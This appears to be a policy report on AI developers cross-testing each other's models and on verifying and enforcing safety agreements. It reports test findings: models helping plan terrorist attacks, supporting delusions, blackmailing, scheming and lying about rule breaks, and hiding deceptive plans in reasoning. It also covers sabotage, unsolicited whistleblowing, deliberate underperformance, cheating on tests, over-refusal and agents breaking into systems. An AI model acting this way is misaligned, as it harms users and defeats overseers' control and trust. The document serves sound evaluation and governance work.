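Anthropic mainly used an AI agent, built on Claude, that posed as a user and tried to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation. Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. OpenAI relied more on fixed sets of questions and simulated jobs.

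| Test | Tester | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Anthropic | The same conversations | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | The same conversations | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
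| Blackmail in a fictional company | Anthropic | 100 samples per result in the standard version | 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, in a modified version |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Not stated | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | 60 questions, each in about 20 variants | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | OpenAI | Not stated | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
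| Scheming | OpenAI | 13 simulated jobs, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the companies |

In the misuse test, Anthropic's agent could give a model background instructions that encouraged it to comply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then gave detailed help with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack or making illegal drugs, usually after just a direct request. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same tasks, but the agent had to give it more elaborate excuses.

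The most worrying form of sycophancy was encouraging a user's delusions. Models typically first suggested that the user seek help, then supported the delusions after the user ignored this advice for a few turns. Bowman and colleagues saw this most often in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3, when instructed to emphasise empathy, went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them.

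OpenAI worked with Apollo Research to design scheming tests that tempted a model to break a rule and then checked whether it lied about doing so. In one task, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* gives average scheming rates below 25% for all the models, with o3 and Sonnet 4 the lowest. When o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning usually included the plan, which makes lies easier to catch. Opus 4's reasoning often left out such language when it deceived in the same way.

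### What the developers learned from their rivals

Some of these results were already public. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic had published results from its blackmail tests, including those for OpenAI's models, and had described whistleblowing by Claude at the release of the Claude 4 models.

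The clearest new findings came from tests that the model's developer didn't normally run. Anthropic found that OpenAI's models also occasionally blew the whistle. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about executives who favoured luxury hotels over slums. OpenAI said that the whistleblowing tests, and others on odd or spiritual behaviour, covered areas it didn't prioritise internally. The new findings for Anthropic were probably Claude's results on OpenAI's in-house tests, especially its very high refusal rate and Opus 4's guarded reasoning.

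Neither paper identifies a serious danger that the tested models' developer admits it had missed. OpenAI said Anthropic's misuse findings broadly matched work it was already doing, and that its own tests had also shown o3 to be robust. Anthropic said it had learned from the results about limitations in its models, but did not list them.

It's also doubtful that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after testing ended, so the findings probably had little influence on its training. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and it had changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy. It didn't say that OpenAI's findings had prompted either improvement.

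There is better evidence that the companies improved their tests. Anthropic said it had found many ways to improve its evaluations through the work, and OpenAI concluded that shared testing software and common standards would make the next round easier. But Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use might achieve more.

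### Models and conduct that the tests did not cover

The 2025 testers had access only to models that the public could already use, and they could not see how the other company trained its models or used them internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later ran on unreleased models, so another exercise with the same scope would not have covered them.

Outsiders can test unreleased models. According to the US standards agency NIST, American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and gave the company their findings first. A developer may let a government test its unreleased models but refuse a competitor, which would learn what the developer's next product can do.

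The companies couldn't run all their tests, even on public models. Anthropic's testing software didn't work well with the interface required by o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, so Anthropic left that model out. It also had to drop tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

A cross-test can show that a model on sale behaves badly, but not whether the developer ran its promised safety checks, which is what the other party to a mutual promise most needs to know. It therefore makes carelessness more likely to be caught only if the carelessness leaves a visible fault in the finished model.

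### Why the scores cannot rank the companies

Both papers warn against precise comparisons, and their results show why. In Anthropic's main misuse test, o3 looked safer than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic then had a different agent question each model without prepared scenarios, in 50 sessions of about half an hour, and o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models.

Unfamiliar software also distorted the results. Anthropic put its instructions for using tools in ordinary text, which suited Claude, instead of using OpenAI's built-in method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. In a sabotage test that did use the built-in method, a model had to finish a harmless task while secretly completing a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often, which made them appear more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the testing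 software, which handicapped OpenAI's models by not preserving their hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

A fair comparison can also fail to reflect the products that customers use. In another test, a model had to act as a maths tutor and refuse to give away answers. OpenAI's models have a dedicated place for a business customer's instructions, and o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 when OpenAI put the tutoring rules there. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left those results out of the comparison.

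Developers also tend to build tests around their own models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming tests against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario with Claude's known faults in mind. Such a test may be unusually hard for the tester's own models and may miss faults that only the rival's models have.

The tester's policies and grading methods also affect the results. OpenAI chose its 60 jailbreak questions from areas its own policies prohibit. Both Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past, which o3 and o4-mini resisted. Opus 4's answer covered segregation laws and biased news reporting, much as a history course might, so not everyone would call it a failure. OpenAI's automatic grader also marked some acceptable answers as failures, most often for Claude. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded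 that these errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. If a penalty had depended on the score, Anthropic could have been penalized because of grading errors.

The hallucination results depend on whether the reader counts total errors or the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The first makes 15 errors and the second makes 50, but each is right on half the questions it answers. OpenAI found roughly this pattern on a set of short factual questions, where o3 and the Claude models had similar ratios of right to wrong answers.

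Averages can also hide differences. A model that schemes in every run of one simulated job and never in the other 12 has an average rate of 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes in 7.7% of runs in every job. The first model's developer may be able to fix its one fault, but the second model is unreliable in all 13 jobs. Samples of 100 runs also leave a wide margin of error, since a measured rate of 9% is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 16%.

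Others tend to leave out these qualifications when they summarise the results. A year later, Mint wrote that the 2025 exercise had reportedly found Anthropic's models more likely to deceive testers by denying rule violations. OpenAI's paper found almost no difference between the two companies on scheming.

OpenAI noticed in 2025 that models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and later research gives more reasons for caution. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, list prompts that are recognisable, too narrow or unrepresentative among the weaknesses of traditional tests. A writer at the safety research group Redwood Research argues that assessments of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than developers claim, partly because a model could deliberately underperform. Anthropic itself published a paper in November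 2026 arguing that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Buyers who want to compare developers are better served by an outsider that gives every model the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one such effort, which the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In tests of whether models cheat to score well, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given, so even with common tests the ranking depends on which danger is measured. Cross-tests are valuable because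 a rival's engineers may think of a test that nobody else has tried.

### The unsigned deal of 2026

The draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Information reported on 21 September, would have required such tests. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

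Accounts of what happened to the talks differ. Rai, Mint and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* all describe negotiations as still under way in late September. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal had fallen through, and quotes a summary from the podcast The AI Daily Brief that the companies had abandoned it "for unknown reasons". SBS's Korean report, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, says the lawyers were finalising the terms early in the year. The Information's source didn't know whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents began breaking into other companies' systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

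These accounts all appear to come from The Information's report, so three outlets describing live talks are no better evidence than one. The headline's past tense, "neared", and SBS's dating of the legal work suggest that the most active phase was over by September. But the companies were still cooperating. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that when OpenAI confirmed its work with Anthropic and Google that month, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the work had been going on for several weeks.

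Ehsan suggests that a lawyer might advise against such a deal because of the risks of distillation, lost trade secrets, and liability for a developer that releases a model after a rival's warning. These worries are sensible, but neither company has confirmed that any of them stopped the deal. The incidents at OpenAI may instead have given both companies more urgent work.

In July, Elon Musk proposed that leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security and give competitors time to review major new models before release, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. He argued that rivals are better placed than governments to spot technical risks, and that government should step in if a company ignores a serious warning. In September, he suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies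 let competitors test their models. He said his rivals hadn't agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Musk's plan would have covered models like those behind the Hugging Face attack only if the companies had been about to release them. The plan would also take a lot of work, because if each of eight or nine companies tested all the others, a single round would involve 56 to 72 tests. It would be more realistic to start with two companies testing a few of each other's models once or twice a year.

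### Clauses for a cross-testing contract

The 2025 exercise relied on goodwill, but regular tests need rules for when a result is damaging or one side suspects the other of cheating. In the model clauses below, the "tester" is the company running the tests and the "developer" is the company whose model is tested. Some tasks go to an independent evaluator that both companies accept. The 2025 exercise is a modest precedent for this, since Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to facilitate it.

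A tester collects the kind of material someone would need to copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its replies. Anthropic's main test in 2025 produced about 26,000 replies from each model, if its published counts are per model. Most were reactions to strange scenarios, which would be poor training material, but transcripts of long programming tasks would be much more useful. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't help if the tester has already trained on it. The developer may be tempted to cheat too, because it can see the tester's questions in its own records and could train its model to pass the test.

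> *Use of test material.* The tester will use outputs from the developer's models only to assess those models and improve its own safety tests, and will not train any model on the outputs. The developer will not train any model on the tester's questions. The tester will send no more than 50,000 requests per model in each round, all from one account that only named staff can use.

The limit on requests protects the developer more than the training ban does, because a breach of the ban would be hard to prove. The developer can enforce the limit automatically, and the limit allows nearly twice as many replies as Anthropic's main test seems to have needed.

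The 2026 draft's promise not to keep data protects secrets, but deleting the data could also destroy the evidence for a disputed finding. OpenAI discovered its grader's errors by reading through the answers, which would have been impossible if they had already been deleted.

> *Records.* The tester will deposit a sealed copy of all outputs with the evaluator and delete its own copies within 30 days of publication. The evaluator will open the sealed copy only to check a sample or settle a dispute, and will destroy it after two years.

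**Terms of service.** AI companies' standard terms commonly forbid customers to try to bypass a model's safeguards or to use its outputs to build competing products. A competitor testing the model tries to bypass its safeguards on purpose. It may also come close to using the outputs to build competing products, since Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it refine its own tools. If the tester doesn't have explicit permission, the developer could close its account as soon as the results looked bad. The developer could also give the tester a more cautious version of the model than customers get.

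> *Permission to test.* For tests within the agreed scope, this contract overrides any term of service that restricts competitors or forbids attempts to bypass safeguards. The developer will supply the version of the model that its customers use, apart from the safeguards listed in the schedule. It may suspend the tester's account only in a security emergency, and will give the evaluator its reasons within 24 hours.

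The evaluator could check the version by sending some of the same questions from an ordinary customer's account.

**Selective publication.** A tester could run 20 tests and publish only the five that make its rival look worst, and the developer could invoke confidentiality to suppress the most important result. Developers' dealings with independent evaluators show that the second danger is real. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish.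 OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

> *Publication.* Before testing starts, each party will give the evaluator a list of the tests it plans to run. It will publish a result for every test on the list, or explain why it has none. The developer of the tested model will have 20 business days to reply, and the tester will publish the reply with the results. Only the evaluator may remove material, and only if it would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The evaluator will state how many passages it removed and why. Both parties will publish on the same day.

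A developer that lists its tests in advance can still withhold scores for tests that did not work. In 2025, Anthropic's agent often struggled to run complicated deception scenarios properly, so Anthropic published no scores for them. Under this clause it could do the same, but readers would know that it had planned the tests and why they failed.

Companies that test each other's models have a reason to be lenient, because each knows the other will soon publish a report on its own models. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would raise barriers for smaller competitors without making anyone much safer. The 2025 papers don't seem lenient. Anthropic published an account of GPT-4.1 explaining how to turn a pathogen into a weapon, and OpenAI published examples of Opus 4 planning misleading answers. But both companies had less to lose then than they would now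 that they face lawsuits and government scrutiny.

> *Candour.* The evaluator will remove the models' names from a random 5% of conversations, grade them again, and publish how far its grades differ from the tester's. Neither party will reduce the other's access, or change any other business between them, because of an unfavourable result.

For a test the size of Anthropic's, 5% is about 60 conversations per model. That's enough to detect consistently generous marking, but not to show whether the tester avoided difficult questions. The evaluator could catch that by adding a few tests of its own. Like an embedded evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with either company.

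These clauses could also cover unreleased models if the companies exchanged tests instead of access. Anthropic would give its tests to the evaluator, which would run them inside OpenAI on a model that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic would learn only whether the model had passed and what kinds of faults appeared, so it would have no outputs to distil. Its engineers couldn't follow up a suspicious answer with a new question, which would be a real loss because both companies' best tests involved long exchanges. OpenAI also couldn't be allowed to see the tests beforehand, or it could prepare the model for them.

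## Verifying what a rival cannot be shown

An evaluator that runs Anthropic's tests inside OpenAI can tell Anthropic whether a model passed without giving Anthropic access to the model. Other promises are harder to check because the evidence for them is among a company's most valuable secrets. OpenAI might have to reveal its training code and data to prove that it trained a model as agreed. It might have to hand over the weights to prove that the model its staff use is the one that passed the tests. Records of what its chips were doing can include customers' conversations, and an attacker could use records of its network connections to find where to break in.

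### The transparency–security trade-off

States have the same difficulty with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why so few arms treaties exist when an arms race is so expensive that both sides would be better off with a treaty that left the balance of power unchanged. They argue that unrestricted inspections could remove each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, which is the usual explanation, but that states refuse them because inspectors would also learn things that could help the other side in a war.

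Monitoring under a treaty must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather break the treaty and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a state can safely accept, no treaty is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when each side can arm and can monitor the other, as two developers would.

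Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors couldn't investigate the weapons without learning about his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. AI developers could make the same mistake, since a rival that refuses to open its training records may be hiding a breach or just its training methods.

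The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles made progress on this problem by narrowing what they tried to verify. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. It later proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, but not how the permitted missiles worked.

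Coe and Vaynman chose the three periods they studied, so their evidence better shows that the trade-off can prevent a treaty than how often it does. Their reasoning still applies to the game between two developers. Suppose a developer learns enough about its rival's methods from an inspection to raise its own payoff from cheating from 5 to 8. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, the required detection probability rises from 0.12 to 0.31. Deeper inspection therefore helps only if it catches enough additional breaches to offset the secrets it reveals.

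### From a promise to a claim that can be checked

An outsider can check a claim only if it specifies the activity, the limit, the period and the machines it covers, so nobody can check a promise "not to race ahead".

| Claim | Evidence needed | Secrets close to that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations in a month | Chip counts, power records, workload logs | Total computing power, timing of the next model |
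| These chips served models to users and trained none | Records of network traffic, repeats of a sample of the work | Customers' conversations |
| The model that staff use is the one that passed the tests | A digital fingerprint of the weights, taken during the tests and again in use | The weights |
| Training followed the agreed code and data | Saved stages of the run, repeats of short stretches | Training methods and data |
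| A hacking test had no internet access | Records of outside connections | Network layout and weak points |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples similar to the claims about serving users, tested models and agreed training code. The article is by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building tools to check such claims.

The fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal what the file contains. A developer can give its rival the string today and show the file to an auditor months later. If the auditor calculates the same string, the developer hasn't altered the file since.

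### Did a training run stay under the limit?

Take the first claim in the table. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and that a real run achieves 40% of that speed. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

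The run would exceed the limit by about 4%. At 38% utilisation it would stay just within the limit, so in a close case the auditor needs to measure the run's actual speed.

A chip count gives an upper limit on how much computation a developer can do. Even at full speed, about 3,850 of these chips could not perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, so a developer with fewer chips than that could prove compliance by having them counted. A developer with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in three days, so counting its chips would provide almost no information about any single run.

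Total electricity use can support an accurate estimate of how much computing took place, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report on how states could check one another's AI. Even detailed power readings can't yet reliably distinguish training from other work. Unlike totals for a whole building, they can also leak secrets, because someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second may be able to extract data from it.

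Workload logs list each job, the chips it used and how long it ran. They separate training from other work, but the developer writes them, so an auditor has to compare them with the other records. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the power records suggest that every chip was busy all month, while the logs account for only 6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the missing 1.2 million chip-hours. That is well under the limit, but if the developer secretly added those operations to a logged run of 9 × 10²⁴, the total would be over it.

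All three kinds of record fail if the auditor doesn't know about some of the chips. A developer could declare 6,000, rent another 4,000 through a partner, and train one model on all of them. The declared site would account for only 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Harack and colleagues point out that it is much harder to show that there are no other chips than to show that a chip exists. An auditor would have to go through purchase records, cloud bills and electricity contracts, and ask the suppliers to confirm them.

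A developer could also split a run by stopping after 6 × 10²⁴ operations, saving the weights, and logging the rest as a new run that starts from them. The contract should therefore require adding up all the computing that went into one model's weights, whatever the developer calls each part and wherever it took place. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check that a run started afresh. The developer declares the source of the random numbers that set the model's starting weights, and the auditor confirms that the first saved weights match, which they wouldn't if the run had continued from an older model.

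The word "month" also leaves a gap. A run could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in the second half of March and the same number in the first half of April, complying in each calendar month but performing nearly twice the limit in about 30 days. The limit should apply to any 30 consecutive days. Even then, it would slow development without capping the total compute used to train a model, because a developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ operations a month for a year, or more than 10²⁶ in total.

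### Letting a sealed computer do the checking

An auditor who reads the logs and saved weights of a training run learns how the developer trains its models. Harack and colleagues propose giving that work to a computer whose contents neither side can read:

1. During training, the developer's data centre produces commitments to the code, data and saved weights, and sends them to the rival.
2. The developer later sends the files themselves, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected.
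3. A computer there confirms that the files match the commitments, then runs the agreed checks. The rival can add test questions that the developer never sees.
4. Both sides receive the result, and the computer deletes the files.

The third step relies on **confidential computing**, in which a chip hides data even from the machine's owner. The chip contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly what software is running. Each side can then confirm that the computer is running the program they agreed on. However, a developer that wanted to cheat could physically attack chips in its own building, and Nvidia didn't design this feature on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

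**Inspection by both sides** works better for code than for hardware. Two companies can read the same checking program line by line, and the chip's signed statement then shows that this program ran. Inspectors can also check a building's wiring and confirm which machines it contains. But an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and inspectors can't see inside it without destroying it, after which the next chip might still be different.

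Harack and colleagues propose putting simpler equipment, which both sides can examine or build together, on the network cables between the machines. It would produce commitments to all the data that passed, and a checker could later repeat a random sample of the work. If 300 randomly chosen pieces all matched, the two sides could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the recorded pieces were false, but the sample would not include any work done on hidden chips.

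**Secure enclosures** are sealed containers around a chip, a rack of chips or a whole data centre. All data enters and leaves through a monitored gateway, and cameras and other sensors detect tampering. Enclosures would let the two sides check work on older chips that can't produce signed reports about themselves. But they would make repairs awkward, because an inspector might have to watch engineers replace broken chips. A determined developer might still smuggle data out by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary numbers.

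These methods are at different stages:

| | Exists | Demonstrated or on trial for AI | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Built into Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | OpenMined's 2024 project on evaluating AI in protected hardware | Proving that all of a data centre's work followed the rules |
| Hardware and code inspected by both sides | Inspections of nuclear sites; rooms where Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine source code | Amodo's pilot, under construction, to record and repeat work on a rack of Nvidia chips | A neutral data centre run for both sides; jointly made checking chips |
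| Secure enclosures | Seals, cameras and tamper sensors | None that Harack and colleagues describe | Sealed racks and data centres with monitored gateways |

Harack and colleagues thought that equipment outside the chips might take only months of concentrated work, and that with serious effort states could verify rules for whole data centres within a few years. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support such tools. Amodo has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and its article gives no results from its pilot. More useful evidence may come from Lucid Computing, a start-up whose test site lets a government-funded team try to defeat the checks and publish its findings, including failures.

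In theory, a zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would make it unnecessary to show anyone the files. In 2025, the method still needed far too much computing power for models of this size.

### A trusted assessor who reports only a verdict

The two companies could instead let one outside organisation see everything and report only that a developer complied, that it didn't, or that the evidence was insufficient. This needs no new hardware. An embedded evaluator could do it if its contract exempted the verdict from redaction.

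Coe and Vaynman say that a third party of this kind could in principle remove the trade-off, but that a state might not trust it. The third party might be biased and keep quiet about cheating, or the other side might penetrate it and obtain the secrets anyway, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

If an assessor gave Anthropic a verdict on OpenAI, Anthropic would have to trust that the assessor was honest, that it was skilled enough to notice a concealed run, and that OpenAI had shown it all the relevant records. Anthropic couldn't repeat the work to check. OpenAI would have to trust the assessor's staff to keep its secrets because, as Harack and colleagues observe, the two sides can wipe a computer's memory but not a person's.

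The assessor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both companies believe it would find half of all breaches and have an even chance of reporting any it found. The detection probability is then 0.25, about twice what the patient developers in the game need. Impatient developers, with d at 0.6, need a probability of 0.74. An assessor that found 90% of breaches and reported 80% of those would fall just short, at 0.72. Replacing a trusted person with a machine is therefore most valuable when the temptation to cheat is strong or the two sides deeply distrust each other.

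Using a sealed computer would also require Anthropic to trust the chip's manufacturer, the checking program and the people who inspected the building. The computer would be no better than a human assessor at finding chips that OpenAI hadn't declared. It is better at repeating thousands of calculations without retaining them, so it makes sense to use it for routine checks and send unclear results to a person, who is better at judging whether two oddly timed runs were really one.

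Even a one-word verdict can reveal secrets if the rival chooses the questions. If Anthropic could ask each week whether OpenAI's largest run had exceeded a new limit, ten answers would narrow the possible range about a thousandfold. The contract should fix the limit in advance and allow one verdict per period. It should also set a deadline for the developer to supply missing records, because a company with something to hide could otherwise keep the evidence insufficient by withholding them.

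### What companies under one legal system can leave out

Harack and colleagues designed their system for governments that might use AI in weapons and would attack each other's equipment with the full resources of an intelligence agency. Two American companies don't need much of it. They don't need a data centre in a neutral country, because neither could seize the equipment if the agreement collapsed. They don't need to make chips together, because both already buy them from the same few suppliers. They also don't need the report's most extreme precaution, which is to have assessors who have seen sensitive material live and work in isolation for years. A confidentiality agreement and a temporary ban on working for a competitor would normally be enough, since a court could enforce them.

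Courts also make paper records more trustworthy. A company that hid 4,000 chips would have to keep them out of its accounts or describe them falsely, and its suppliers, bankers and staff could have to testify about them under oath. More people would therefore have to lie to hide the chips, though concealment would still be possible.

Companies have fewer ways than states to check on a rival. A government can watch a rival's construction sites by satellite and recruit spies. Companies can buy satellite images and read planning applications, but they can't lawfully use spies to get each other's records. They depend more on what the rival agrees to reveal, so the narrow claims, the search for undeclared chips and the fixed verdicts from the work on states also apply to companies.

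Protection against foreign spies also carries over, because an assessor that held several developers' secrets would be an obvious target. Confidential computing could help even if the two companies trusted the assessor completely, since there would be less readable material to steal. If a Chinese developer joined the agreement, the neutral data centre and jointly inspected equipment would become relevant again.

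OpenAI and Anthropic could begin with an agreed list of chips and a quarterly verdict from an assessor they both accept. They should also start producing commitments to their training records immediately, even if they do not plan to use a sealed computer. A commitment can prove only that nobody has altered the records since it was made, so one made after a dispute begins cannot show whether they were altered earlier.

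## Agreeing what follows a bad finding, within the law

Suppose an assessor tells Anthropic that OpenAI exceeded an agreed training limit, and Anthropic does nothing. OpenAI keeps whatever it gained and loses nothing. As in the repeated game, even the certainty of being caught won't deter a developer if no loss follows.

The parties should agree in advance how to respond to a bad finding, while none of them knows which developer the response will apply to. Without an agreed response, a developer that is tempted to cheat may reasonably bet that nobody will react. A report can still be useful in that case, because rivals may find the same fault in their own systems, and customers, staff or legislators may react if the report becomes public.

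### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | A mistake the developer admits and can fix quickly, such as a missing log | Nobody else learns from it |
| Deadline for a fix | A serious fault that poses no immediate danger | Somebody has to confirm the fix |
| Notice to all members | A missed deadline, or a fault that rivals may share | Shows competitors a weakness |
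| Publication | Repeated or concealed breaches | May help attackers if the fault remains |
| Loss of access to shared information | A member that won't report or admit assessors | Leaves that member less able to make its models safe |
| Referral to a regulator | A suspected crime, or a danger the developer won't address | The regulator may lack the power or the will to act |
| Pause by one developer | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | Rivals gain ground |
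| Pause by all developers | A danger that similar models probably share | Holds back careful developers and carries the highest legal risk |

Most bad findings should lead to a mild response first, but a dangerous one may justify a severe response immediately. For example, an evaluator might discover that a developer never ran an agreed hacking test on a model its staff already use. The contract could give the developer 10 business days to run it. If the developer missed that deadline, the evaluator would tell all members, and after another 20 business days it would announce publicly that the test was overdue. If the developer ran the test and the model failed badly, staff would stop using the model until the developer had added an agreed safeguard.

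These steps should follow automatically, because rivals that expect to be at fault someday may be reluctant to punish one another. A developer that disputes a finding should be able to ask for a second evaluator, but any urgent precautions should stay in force in the meantime. Developers should face milder responses for faults they report themselves, or they will have little reason to look for faults.

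Referral works only if the regulator can impose a large enough loss. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its audit and reporting rules. If skipping the audit let a developer release a model that earned more than $1 million a day in profit, the fine alone would not deter the developer.

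### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. **Evaluation:** Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. **Individual pause:** If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
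3. **Coordinated pause:** Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigation:** Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. **Resumption:** Developers restart work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step removes one reason to hide a failure. A developer that stops alone for a six-week fix falls six weeks further behind its competitors, but its position stays roughly the same if they all stop too. However, a developer that is already behind might welcome its own failure, because that would also stop the leader. An independent evaluator should therefore confirm the failure before anyone else has to pause.

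It is also hard to decide which models are similar. Two models with the same general ability may differ greatly in how much information they can give about dangerous viruses. The evaluator could instead run the failed test on each rival's model and pause only those that also fail. The ban on related research keeps details from attackers, but it may also keep them from outside researchers who could find a fix.

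Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each under US antitrust law.

**Voluntary pausing** relies on public pressure, with no promises between developers. It carries little legal risk because the relevant law applies to agreements, not to a company's independent decisions. It may also achieve little. A 2023 open letter asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

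**A pausing agreement** is a contract in which developers hire a third party to run the tests, tell one another about failures, and promise to stop certain work until it is safe to resume. This is the most strictly reciprocal version, and it carries considerable legal risk because competitors would be agreeing to supply less.

**A mutual auditor** tests every developer's models under separate contracts. Each developer promises the auditor to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. One developer's failure therefore stops the others' work, although the developers sign nothing with one another. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.

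**A legal requirement** would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, but it would be hard to pass. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of several bills that would go further than the White House's plans. A law that allowed a dangerous system to be shut down would still need rules about when rivals must stop too.

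Felstead points out that commitment, notice, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause effective, but also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had an agreement.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

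This protects Anthropic from falling behind by being the only careful developer. But if two developers adopted the condition and were nearly level, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would pause, even though the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest then. The promise is also hard to check, because an outsider would need to know how far ahead Anthropic was.

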